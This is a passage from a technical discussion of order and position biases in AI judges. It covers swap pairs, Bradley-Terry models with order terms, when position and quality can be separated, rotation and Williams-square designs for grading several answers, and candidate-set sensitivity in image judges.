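The same study suggests that some recent judges hardly need the second call. It included five language models from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond the changes from repeating the prompt, compared with 37% and 21% for two models from 2024. This result may not carry over to harder pairs, since models from earlier in 2026 flipped on nearly half of LechMazur's lightly edited stories. Judging a few hundred pairs from the actual task in both orders would show whether it is worth paying for the second call on the rest. Cost matters less for typed decision models, which were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language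 models. Two calls to a typed decision model would cost about one eighteenth as much as one call to a 2026 language model.

### When log-odds are missing or unreliable

Averaging log-odds gives the exact answer in theory, but many judges don't report a probability. Like most AI judges, the language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study wrote a short explanation ending in a verdict.

A researcher can estimate the probability by repeating the call several times in each order. This works badly when one answer nearly always wins, because a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. In the running example, the better answer has a 28% chance of winning all ten calls when it is in the first slot. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt would produce infinite log-odds every time.

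A researcher comparing two models over many prompts can also calculate model A's win rate separately for each slot, convert the two rates to log-odds and average those. If the quality gap is 1 on every prompt, the rates are 88.1% and 50%, and the result is 1. But if A is better by 3 on half the prompts and worse by 1 on the others, the average gap is still 1 and the result is only 0.53, because averaging over prompts flattens the curve just as averaging over orders does. Even with an unbiased judge, the result would be 0.45.

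A third option is to use graded verdicts and take half the difference between the grades from the two orders, as *The Format is the Filter* does. This cancels a constant slot preference without any log-odds. According to the paper, the result can be distorted near the ends of its scale. If the judge's preference for an answer is 2 and its slot preference is 1, the grades should be +3 and −1. The scale stops at +2, so the first grade becomes +2, and the calculation gives a preference of 1.5 and a slot preference of 0.5. The method also assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large.

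Judges that do report probabilities can be overconfident, and averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more weight. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 99.9% chance of being better when it appears first and 20% when it appears second. Averaging the probabilities gives 60%, while averaging the log-odds gives 94%, because the step from 99% to 99.9% counts for almost as much as the step from 50% to 91%. One of the typed decision models, Solar Decide, was 90% sure of its verdicts on average but right only 67% of the time. Another, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a very confident verdict may come back as 1.00, which has no finite log-odds. With judges like these, the shrinkage from averaging probabilities may do less harm than the exact method.

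### Position effects that do not cancel

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the slot bonus even if its size varies between pairs, say 2 for one pair and 0.5 for another, because each answer in a pair gets the same bonus once. The bonus does not cancel if it depends on which answer is in the slot.

Suppose the first slot adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the answer in it when that answer is the better one, but only 0.5 when it is the worse one. If the true gap is 1, the better answer's log-odds are 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 when it is first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it is second. These average to 1.5 instead of 1. A judge with a true preference of 1.5 and a constant first-slot bonus of 1 would produce the same log-odds, so we can't detect the error from the two orders alone.

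Order effects of this more complicated kind are common in people. *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which participants compared two durations or two levels of brightness, for example, where one was a fixed standard and the other varied. Participants were generally better at telling the two apart when the standard came first. Order therefore changed their sensitivity to the difference and didn't merely add a constant bias towards one position.

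In an evaluation that compares every system with a fixed baseline, a judge might have a sensitivity of 1.2 when the baseline comes first and 0.8 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would give every system a sensitivity of 1, and equal answers would still be scored as equal. But a single position term would not describe how order affects the judge, and systems judged in only one order would be on a different scale from the rest.

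Perception researchers often pool the responses from both orders before they fit a curve. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, object that order effects make the pooled data impossible to interpret. In the running example, the flattened curve's sensitivity of 0.79 could come from an unbiased judge with a weak grasp of quality or from a better judge with a slot preference. The researcher can tell these judges apart only by storing each verdict with its order, not just the average of the two.

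## Estimating the order effect and removing it afterwards

A researcher who has stored each verdict with the order of the answers can estimate the order effect from the verdicts and remove it by calculation. This doesn't require judging every pair twice, and it can sometimes correct data in which one source's answers came first too often. But it relies on a model of how position affects the judge, and some sets of verdicts don't contain enough information to separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

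### The Bradley-Terry model with an order term

In 1977, the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe two uses for it. In a taste test, people may prefer a sample simply because it came first, and in sport, a team may do better at home. If π_i is the strength of item i (e raised to the power of its score), the probability that i beats j when i comes first is

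Pr(i beats j) = e^β π_i / (e^β π_i + π_j)

The first slot multiplies the odds by e^β, which is the same as adding β to the log-odds.

Suppose the judge in the running example compares the same two answers 1,000 times in each order. The better answer wins 881 times from the first slot and 500 times from the second, which gives log-odds of 2 and 0. The model therefore requires

γx + β = 2

γx − β = 0

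Half the sum of the two log-odds gives γx = 1, and half the difference gives β = 1. The data determine only the product γx, so a researcher needs several judges, or a fixed scale for quality, to learn anything about γ alone.

With many items and uneven numbers of comparisons, a program searches for the scores and the β that make the observed verdicts most probable. Butler and Whelan point out that the fitted model's expected number of wins matches the actual number for every item, and also for the first slot. In the example, the better answer won 1,381 of the 2,000 comparisons, and so did the first slot. A fit without β has to match only the better answer's count. It estimates the gap at 0.80, which predicts 1,381 wins for the better answer but only 1,000 for the first slot.

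*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes software that offers the order term as a standard option. Unlike averaging log-odds over two calls, fitting the model doesn't require the judge to report probabilities or every pair to appear in both orders.

If a judge can declare a tie, the model of its verdicts needs one more term. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each answer has a weight (its strength, multiplied by e^β if it comes first) and a tie has a weight proportional to the square root of the product of the two. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the better answer in the running example wins 66.5% of the time from the first slot, ties 24.5% and loses 9.0%. From the second slot, the three outcomes are equally likely. Leaving out the ties gives the same win rates as before, 88.1% and 50%, so the estimate of β is still 1. Counting each tie as half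 a win instead gives 78.8% and 50%, which shrinks the estimates of both the quality gap and β to 0.66. Butler and Whelan consider half-wins workable for estimating strengths but not probabilities.

### When position and quality can be separated

A program may return a value for β even when the verdicts don't determine it. Suppose a baseline always comes first against many rivals. The log-odds that it beats a rival are

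baseline's score − rival's score + β

Raising the baseline's score by 1 and lowering β by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so these verdicts alone cannot show how the rivals compare with the baseline, however many rivals or prompts are added. The rivals can still be compared with each other, because the bonus was the same for all of them.

*DIAL* gives an exact test for whether the verdicts determine β. The comparisons must link all the items, directly or through others. A loop is a chain of comparisons that returns to its starting item. Its total is the number of steps that leave the item that came first in the comparison, minus the number that leave the item that came second. β is identifiable if and only if at least one loop has a nonzero total.

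The test works because quality differences cancel around a loop: (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. The log-odds around the loop must therefore add up to β times the loop's total. A pair judged in both orders is a loop of two steps with a total of 2. Three items compared in a ring, each pair in one order only, give a total of 3:

| First slot | Second slot | Quality gap | Log-odds that the first wins | Win rate of the first |
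|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| B | C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| C | A | −2 | −1 | 26.9% |

The log-odds add up to 3, so β is 1, and subtracting it from each row recovers the quality gaps.

Any three items that have all been compared with each other make β identifiable, because three steps of plus or minus 1 can't add up to zero. The order within each pair still affects precision. If A came first against both B and C, and B came first against C, the loop's total would be 1. If each item came first once, the total would be 3 in magnitude, and the same random error in the log-odds would produce a third as much error in β.

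Comparing two of the rivals with each other helps to estimate the order effect, because it completes a triangle with the baseline, and the order effects around a triangle don't cancel. Adding a second baseline that also always comes first doesn't help, because every loop then alternates between baselines and rivals, so the order effects around it sum to zero.

A ring depends more heavily on the model than a swap pair does. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A regardless of order, the ring above would make this look like a first-slot preference. A swap pair avoids the problem because the judge sees the same two answers in both orders.

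Verdicts from other judges can also make up for a poor design. Suppose those verdicts establish that the baseline equals one rival and is better than another by 2. If a judge that always saw the baseline first gives log-odds of 1 and 3, its sensitivity and its β must both be 1. *DIAL* proves a more general version, which requires the judges to share enough of their view of quality.

### Estimating β from swap pairs

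The ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips is e^(2β), so half its natural logarithm estimates β without requiring an estimate of quality. Liu and colleagues use a general form of this method for answers that a judge compared several times in both orders. Groups in which the judge always chose the same answer provide no information about position, which left 2,635 informative groups out of 4,201.

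In the running example, 200 swap pairs would produce about 88 first-slot flips and 12 second-slot flips, giving an estimate of 1 for β with a standard error of about 0.15. With only 30 swap pairs, there is a 16% chance of getting no second-slot flips, which would make the estimate infinite. Butler and Whelan describe the same problem in Bradley-Terry fits generally, and say that when a fitting program doesn't converge, the usual reason is that some of the best-fitting values are infinite.

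Liu and colleagues avoid infinite estimates with a penalty that, for simple swap pairs, amounts to adding half a flip to each count. Thirteen first-slot flips and no second-slot flips then give an estimated β of 1.65, still well above the true value of 1.

The method also assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent. GPT-4o-mini's lopsided flips in *BayesJudge* would give a β of −1.16, about twice the fitted value.

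### A separate term for each judge

Judges differ in which slot they favour, so a panel of judges needs more than one β. Liu and colleagues' full model, OSCAR, gives judge k its own sensitivity and position term, while all the judges share one set of scores for the models they evaluate:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ_k (score of first − score of second) + β_k + length term + family term

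The length term depends on the ratio of the answers' lengths, and the family term applies when exactly one of the answers comes from the judge's own model family. Both terms also vary by judge.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 65,208 existing verdicts from four datasets, each with 10 to 20 judges. They used log loss to measure how well different versions of the model predicted verdicts on questions left out of the fit. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

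| Dataset | No bias terms | Length only | Position only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 0.623 | 0.622 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.437 | 0.436 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.529 | 0.522 |

The position term alone reduced log loss by 14% to 23%, while the length term alone never reduced it by more than about 1%.

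Adding a position term can improve predictions of biased verdicts without making the scores more accurate, so Liu and colleagues compared the scores with 1,689 human votes on answers from six models in MT-Bench. Without the term, the scores from AI verdicts ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. With it, GPT-4 came first, and the order of all six models matched the human votes. The adjusted scores also predicted individual human votes slightly better, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the adjustment only swapped two neighbouring models on one dataset.

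The position term had a larger effect on which judges looked weak, because omitting it shrinks a judge's estimated sensitivity. Including it changed the list of the three least sensitive judges on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, it moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges and raised its sensitivity from 0.014 to 0.604, on a scale comparable across the two fits. Without the term, someone dropping the three least sensitive judges would have removed Mixtral-8x7B because of its position preference.

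The adjustment doesn't rescue every judge. On the In-House data, Mixtral-8x7B's estimated sensitivity on held-out questions was zero even with a position term.

### Repairing unbalanced data

An order term is most valuable when the order was not balanced. In Liu and colleagues' example, in which the better answer came first 40% of the time, adding the term raises the estimated sensitivity from 0.528 to its true value of 1. Leaving the term out can also make the estimate too high. It would be about 1.08 if the better answer came first 60% of the time, so chance differences in ordering could make one judge look twice as sensitive as an identical one.

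Collecting more verdicts can make the results more misleading if the fit has no bias terms. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, 95% confidence intervals from such a fit contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and only 36% with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The full model's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The full model also identified the best candidate in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 when the fit adjusted only for length.

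In these simulations, the judges behaved exactly as the model assumes. *DIAL* provides a harder test, using more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 real judges, collected in both orders on three benchmarks that also have human votes. The researchers took the five judges whose verdicts changed most when the order was reversed. They kept all the verdicts in one order but only 5% of those in the reverse order, then checked how well the resulting scores predicted human votes left out of the fit.

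A Bradley-Terry fit that ignored order and pooled the judges became much worse under this imbalance, while the fits with an order term for each judge stayed stable. When the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of its content, the methods that ignored order got worse again, but those with order terms remained stable.

On Chatbot Arena, the order-aware fits remained stable even as the researchers reduced the share of reversed verdicts to zero. This is possible because the dataset includes 189 of the 190 possible pairings of its 20 models. It therefore contains many triangles, which, by the loop test, determine β without any swap pairs.

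### Why length bias is harder to remove

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows why adding a term for length, as is done for order, fails to remove length bias when every item has a fixed length and its own quality score.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73.1% of the time after adjustment for position, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. The long answer might be better by 1 on the log-odds scale, with no length bias. Or the two answers might be equally good, and the judge might add 1 to the log-odds of the longer one. Both explanations predict the same verdicts in both orders, and also when either answer is compared with any third answer.

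The paper checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The data fitted every possible value of the length bias equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A program can still return an estimate if it assumes that length and quality are unrelated, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. When longer answers are better, the correction removes some of the credit for their quality. In the paper's tests, correction started to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

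There are two ways to get the missing information. A researcher can write the same content in a short and a long version, which works like a swap pair for length and made the bias identifiable. Or they can collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With labels for at least ten items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, although the paper's results only show that the true error rate is at most 6%.

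OSCAR can estimate a length term because it scores models, not individual answers, and each model writes answers of many lengths. But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones, in which case the length term partly measures quality.

Favouritism towards a judge's own model family causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with two families, each with one judge and one model. If both judges split their verdicts evenly, the models may be equal and the judges fair. The verdicts would also be even if one model were better by 1 in log-odds, its own family's judge marked it down by 1, and the other judge marked its own family's model up by 1. The first judge would then be biased against its own family, which the verdicts don't rule out. Adding a judge from a third family makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

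### Subtracting the slot preference from a single verdict

If a judge reports probabilities, a researcher can estimate the order effect β once and then correct each later verdict. The researcher shows the judge a few hundred pairs in both orders and averages the log-odds it gives to whichever answer is in the first slot. Each answer occupies that slot once, so differences in quality cancel out and the average is β. Every later pair needs only one call, and the researcher subtracts β from the log-odds of the first answer.

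In the running example, the better answer has log-odds of 2 when it comes first, and subtracting 1 leaves the correct value of 1. When the worse answer comes first, it has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 1 gives −1, so the better answer is again ahead by 1.

The correction changes the winner only when the judge's preference for the first answer was weaker than its preference for the first slot. With β = 1, these are the pairs where the judge gave the first answer a probability between 50% and 73.1%.

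When a judge returns only a verdict, with no probability to adjust, the researcher can still estimate β on one set of questions and keep it fixed when fitting scores to many verdicts on another. Liu and colleagues did this when they tested how much sensitivity judges lose.

A poor estimate of β does more harm when one model always comes first in the later comparisons than when the order is balanced. Suppose the true β is 1 but the estimate is 1.15, which is off by one standard error with 200 swap pairs. If model A always comes first, the adjustment puts it 0.15 too low against every rival. If the order is balanced, two equal models are still estimated as equal, and a Bradley-Terry fit with β fixed at 1.15 gives a gap of about 1.07 instead of 1 in the running example. Shuffling is therefore worthwhile even when a researcher plans to adjust the results.

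Correcting with an estimate from the wrong setting can be worse than not correcting at all. A new prompt layout can reverse a judge's slot preference, as one did for DeepSeek-V3.1. If β changes from +1 to −1, subtracting the old estimate doubles the bias, and the probability that the judge prefers the second of two equal answers rises from 73.1% to 88.1%.

### What a single number per judge misses

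*LLMAdBench* shows how much an order term can vary. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations with chatbots and placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after each answer. Eight AI judges compared these versions in pairs, in both orders, and answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. The advertisement carried a label marking it as sponsored in one condition and no label in the other.

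The table gives the order terms for overall preference, where a positive value favours the first version. It also gives the share of verdicts that were inconsistent after a swap, including changes to or from a tie.

| Judge | Order term, labelled | Order term, unlabelled | Inconsistent, labelled | Inconsistent, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 13% | 23% |
| Kimi-K3 | −0.19 | −0.10 | 15% | 23% |
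| Grok-4.1 | −0.19 | −0.28 | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.59 | −0.67 | 24% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.87 | −0.76 | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.47 | 32% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.58 | −0.53 | 33% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.80 | −0.65 | 40% | 45% |

Seven of the eight judges leaned towards the second version, and Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first. The human annotators barely leaned either way, choosing the first version in about 51% of the comparisons where they named a winner.

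GPT-5.4's order terms for overall preference were too small to distinguish from zero, yet 13% to 23% of its verdicts were inconsistent. Some of these inconsistencies may be random, and others may come from opposite slot preferences that cancel in the average. Subtracting −0.04 from its log-odds would not correct either kind.

GPT-5.4's result for overall preference also does not hold for the other questions. Across the six questions and two conditions, 7 of its 12 order terms differed significantly from zero, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Llama 4 Maverick's order term nearly doubled when the label was absent, so using its labelled estimate to correct unlabelled verdicts would leave about half of the effect in place.

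These figures probably understate the order effects on individual pairs. The fitted model has one strength for each of the four advertisement positions, although the best position must vary between conversations. Averaging over that variation pulls the order terms towards zero.

When the order effect varies by task, a single β can give an accurate overall result but misleading results for each task. Suppose two models are equally good, model A always comes first, and the judge's β is 1.5 on coding prompts and 0.5 on writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, a single β fitted to swap pairs would be about 0.94. After adjusting for it, the models tie overall, but A seems better by 0.56 at coding and worse by 0.44 at writing. Balancing the order within each task would prevent both errors.

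*DIAL* simulated such variation with ten items and four judges, where one item in each pair came first 75% of the time. The order effect varied from pair to pair, but the fit used only one term per judge. As the standard deviation of that variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. This was still better than fitting scores to the 800 available human comparisons alone, which gave 0.89. The simulation is a favourable case, however, because the variation was random and unrelated to quality. An order effect that grew with an answer's quality would not average out.

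More detailed models can capture some of this variation. A researcher can fit a separate term for each task and prompt layout, but each term needs its own swap pairs or loops. Butler and Whelan describe a version for sport that gives every team one strength at home and another away. The equivalent for AI judges would give each model one score for the first slot and one for the second, which doubles the number of scores to estimate. Butler and Whelan add that when a single home advantage seems to fit the results, there may be too little data to show that it differs between teams. Similarly, a judge's β may look constant after a few hundred comparisons because there is too little data to show that it varies.

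The order effect may also depend on the quality of the items. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this. Fitting such a model to AI judges would require enough swap pairs at different levels of quality to show how the slot bonus changes. The pairs closest in quality would be the most informative, since position changes their verdicts most often.

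## Grading three or more answers together

Two answers can appear in only two orders, so a swap pair covers both. A list of n answers has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is six for three answers, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight.

In a list, an answer's grade can also depend on its neighbours. In a pair, B's only neighbour is A, but in a list of four, B may come right after A, C or D. The judge may grade B differently each time, as some human judges grade a performance differently when it follows a very good or very poor one.

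Order can strongly affect a judge's choice in short lists. In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images, picked the best of three or four pictures for each of 300 prompts. It chose the first picture 48.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. When it saw the same pictures in three different orders, its pick changed on 59.7% of prompts. A larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, had almost no preference for any position.

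*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that read several texts in one prompt and score each one. When one judge scored responses in ten random orders, its top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others on 65.4% of prompts. Any two orders disagree less often, because an occasional change is more likely to appear across ten orders than across two.

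### Rotations and Williams squares

A researcher who can't run all 24 orders of four answers can choose four orders that put each answer in each slot once. These orders form a Latin square, which Richardson defines in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* as a grid where each symbol occurs once in each row and once in each column. The easiest way to make one is to start with any order and move the first answer to the end to get each new order.

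| Call | Rotations | Williams square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In the rotations, B comes directly after A in three calls and is first in the other, so it never comes directly after C or D. In the Williams square, each answer comes directly after every other answer exactly once.

*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) found that n orders are enough for this when n is even, but that 2n are needed when n is odd. Three answers therefore need all six possible orders. Tasting researchers took up the designs because one sample can affect the next. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) published tables for tastings of 4 to 16 samples, and *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer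 research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) describes Williams squares as widely used.

For example, suppose that B, C and D are equally good, A is poor, and any answer gains 1 point when it comes straight after A. With the rotations, B gains 0.75 points on average while C and D gain nothing, so B wrongly comes out ahead. With the Williams square, B, C and D each gain 0.25 points on average, so they tie.

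A small error remains because A can't follow itself. It doesn't get the 0.25 points that the others receive, so it looks 0.25 points worse than it is. Balance alone doesn't remove this error, but Williams intended the designs to help researchers estimate such carry-over effects and adjust their results.

A taster is affected only by earlier samples, but an AI judge usually reads the whole list before grading anything, so later answers can also affect a grade. The Williams square also balances the effect of the answer immediately after, because each answer comes directly before every other answer once. It does not balance effects from answers further away. Williams gives larger designs that balance the effects of any number of earlier items, as long as the effects are additive. These designs need n(n − 1) orders and exist when n is a prime or a power of a prime. Eight answers need 56 calls,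 as many as judging all 28 pairs in both orders.

When an evaluation covers many prompts, a cheaper precaution is to assign the letters A, B and so on to the answers at random for each prompt. If model B's answer always follows model A's, a neighbour effect can give B a lasting advantage. With random letters, different models get that advantage on different prompts, so it tends to even out. According to Richardson, Ronald Fisher, who proposed Latin squares for experiments in 1925, also wanted researchers to draw the square at random.

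### What rotation leaves behind

Rotation removes a slot effect completely if each slot adds a fixed amount. Suppose an option's score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is c + b_j, where c measures how well the option fits and b_j is the bonus for slot j. Over four rotations, the average is

[(c + b₁) + (c + b₂) + (c + b₃) + (c + b₄)] / 4 = c + the average bonus

The average bonus is the same for every option, so it favours none of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for lists of any length, provided the system averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities.

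Real models fit this assumption only roughly. Eleven models sorted bank customers' questions and newsgroup posts, with 20 options for each task. Reversing the list of options changed about 33% of answers on both tasks. Averaging over all the rotations reduced this to 13.8% for the bank questions and 18.3% for the newsgroup posts.

Apart from rounding errors, the remaining changes must come from how the other options are arranged around each one. In rotations of ABCD, for example, B follows A, but in rotations of the reversed list, DCBA, it follows C. Slot effects can't explain the changes, because each option appears in all 20 slots whether or not the list is reversed. Even a slot bonus that differed between options would add the same total both times.

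Rotation still raised the accuracy of all eleven models on both tasks, by an average of 7.2 points on banking and 5.9 on newsgroups. It made no measurable difference to accuracy on a benchmark with only two to six options per question.

Zhang and colleagues point out that sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them would give the same result whatever order the user listed them in. But this hides the neighbour effect without removing it, because each option always has the same neighbours. If a researcher sorted model-written answers this way, answers from a model that often opens with the same word could also repeatedly end up beside those from the same rival models.

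Running a full set of rotations takes a lot of computation for long lists. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping as soon as one option had a large enough lead in the running average. In two of four tests, they could verify that the early answer matched the full one at least 99% of the time, using about 9 of 20 rotations in one test and 11 of 18 in the other. They could not verify that level of agreement in the remaining two tests.

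Combining a judge's choices over even a few orders can help. When Seo took the small judge's majority choice over three orders, its picks beat random ones by 0.065 points on a human rating scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.039 with one order. Always choosing the best picture would have beaten random picks by 0.199 points.

An alternative is to stop the options from influencing each other inside the model, which Zhang and colleagues did on an 18-option task by blocking attention between options and giving each the same starting position. The order then had almost no effect, but accuracy fell to 4.2%, slightly below the 5.6% expected from guessing, compared with 63.3% for averaged rotations. The model needs to process the options together to choose well, and this also lets their order affect the choice.

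Frohmann and colleagues instead trained judges to depend less on order. Their training objective has two parts:

error against a teacher model's score + λ × variation in the judge's own scores across orders

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. Without the first part, a judge could satisfy the objective by giving every text the same score. In tests on selecting relevant documents, one call to a judge trained this way gave more consistent selections than averaging over ten orders with a judge without this training. But the penalty compares different orders of the same texts, so it does not directly address the effect of adding or removing a text.

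### When a worse candidate changes the winner

If a judge prefers A to B, adding a candidate D that it considers worse than both should not make it switch to B. Chang, Cheng and colleagues call this failure candidate-set sensitivity in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026). In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from a set of three. The researchers then added an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had rated 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone, and the judge switched to B.

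To measure how common this is, they took the three images that people had ranked highest for each of 300 prompts and added a fourth. The judge had to rate the added image at least one point below both A and B when scoring each image alone, and to prefer both A and B to it in pairs, in both orders. They tried up to fifty such images for each set, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner depended on which one they had added.

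If A and B are nearly level, some trivial difference among fifty images will probably change the winner, even if the judge ignores what they show. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image, which differed only by tiny changes in compression, position and brightness. The results show how often the winner changes because of the judge's own instability.

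| Judge | Winner depends on which worse image | Winner depends on which near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% |

The differences of 22 to 31 percentage points show that the content of a losing image can affect which of the others wins, but they do not measure how likely a particular loser is to change the result. When the researchers added a single image to the original three, Qwen3-VL-8B switched to another of the three in 26.8% of sets if the added image was worse, 26.2% if it was a near-copy, and 22.4% even if it was a plain grey square.

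The effect is largest when the leading candidates are close. The difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8 when the candidates were images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

Averaging over rotations does little about this, since every rotation still includes the added image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, averaging over all four rotations only reduced the difference between worse images and near-copies from 31.1 points to 26.3. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference rose from 22.4 to 24.7, because averaging made the judge steadier against near-copies but hardly changed its response to the varied images. A Williams square, or even all 24 orders, would have the same weakness, because these designs balance where each candidate appears but still include the same four candidates in every call.

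Most of this evidence concerns images, but Chang and colleagues also tested written answers to questions about pictures. They had Qwen3-VL-8B choose among three answers, one of them deliberately weak and added for the test. The winner depended on which weak answer they added in 45.9% of cases, compared with 9.7% for near-copies. This is strong evidence that text can have the same effect, though it comes from only one fairly small judge.

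The question is still open for closed commercial models. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the images that had most affected Qwen3-VL-8B, and these changed Opus's pick no more often than repeating the question did. But repeating the question changed the pick in 18.3% of sets, which would hide a modest effect, and the researchers did not search for images that affected Opus in particular.

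### Comparing the candidates in pairs

D can't influence a judge that sees only A and B. Chang and colleagues use this in their Swap-Pair method, which has the judge compare every pair in both orders and adds the two log-odds for each candidate. A constant slot bonus cancels, as in any swap, and the result for A against B stays the same whatever else is in the list.

Combining those results can still let a losing answer change which answer wins. Suppose A beats B by 0.5 in summed log-odds, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. Each has one win, so the method breaks the tie by adding up their margins. A has 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, B has −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, and C has −3 + 3 = 0, so B wins. If a fourth answer, D, loses to A and B but beats C, then A and B have two wins each, and A wins the tie because it beat B. Adding D changes the winner from B to A, even though A, B and C compare with each other exactly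 as before.

Swap-Pair prevents this by first removing any candidate that loses to a rival which also beats everything that candidate beats. The simplest case is a candidate that loses to everyone. Here D drops out because B beats both D and C, the only candidate D beats, and B wins as before. Chang and colleagues prove that adding a candidate that this rule removes can never change the winner as long as the pair results stay fixed.

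The researchers compared several methods on groups of eight images that one generator had made for the same prompt, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The table's exchange column gives the extra share of groups whose winner changed when they replaced a losing image with other losers, beyond the changes caused by near-copies. The last column scores each method's picks using a separate model of human preferences, where 0% is a random pick and 100% is the best of the eight.

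| Method | Calls | Winner changes after reordering | Extra changes after exchanging a loser | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 8 | 0% | 0 points | 43.1% |
| One list | 1 | 62.5% | 17.6 points | 47.5% |
| List, averaged over rotations | 8 | 25.0% | 11.8 points | 58.0% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 48.4% | 0 points | 47.7% |
| Pairs, both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6% | 0 points | 56.1% |
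| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 0 points | 64.2% |

Grading each image alone avoids any effect from the order of the images or the presence of others, but the judge's scores from 1 to 10 are too coarse to separate similar images. Counting votes does worse than Swap-Pair because it records a tie whenever the two orders disagree, which happened with 45% of the pairs of leading images in the earlier test. When images tie for first place, the vote-counting method picks whichever came first. Summing the log-odds usually breaks these ties, and this accounts for most of Swap-Pair's lead, since choosing the image with the most wins, without eliminating any images first, still achieved 62.7%.

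Averaging a list over rotations seems more efficient. It achieved 58.0% with eight calls, slightly more than vote counting achieved with 56 calls. Swap-Pair can also stop early when only the winner is needed, because a candidate that beats all seven rivals must win, and 14 calls are enough to show that it beats them. If the method starts with the winner of a single list and switches to a stronger candidate when the current one loses, it needs 24.3 calls on average and always makes the same choice as the full procedure.

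### Rebuilding a ranking from grades given one by one

Sometimes a judge has to grade each answer before seeing the next, as judges at a skating contest do. The difficulty is that an early grade has to anticipate answers the judge hasn't seen. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* describes the grades with a simple formula. If the item in position t ranks r-th among the items seen so far, counting up from the worst, its score is

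r / (t + 1) + random noise

The first item always gets about ½, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. If every order is equally likely, scores given this way are, on average, as close as possible to each item's final standing.

The correction reads each score as a rank among the items so far and inserts the item at that place. Suppose the worst of three answers comes first, then the best, then the middle one, and there is no noise:

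| Position | Answer | Rank so far | Score | Rebuilt order, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | worst |
| 2 | Best | 2 of 2 | 2/3 | worst, best |
| 3 | Middle | 2 of 3 | 2/4 | worst, middle, best |

The worst and middle answers both score ½. The correction separates them because a score of ½ in third position indicates that the answer ranks second of three, while the same score in first position gives no information about rank.

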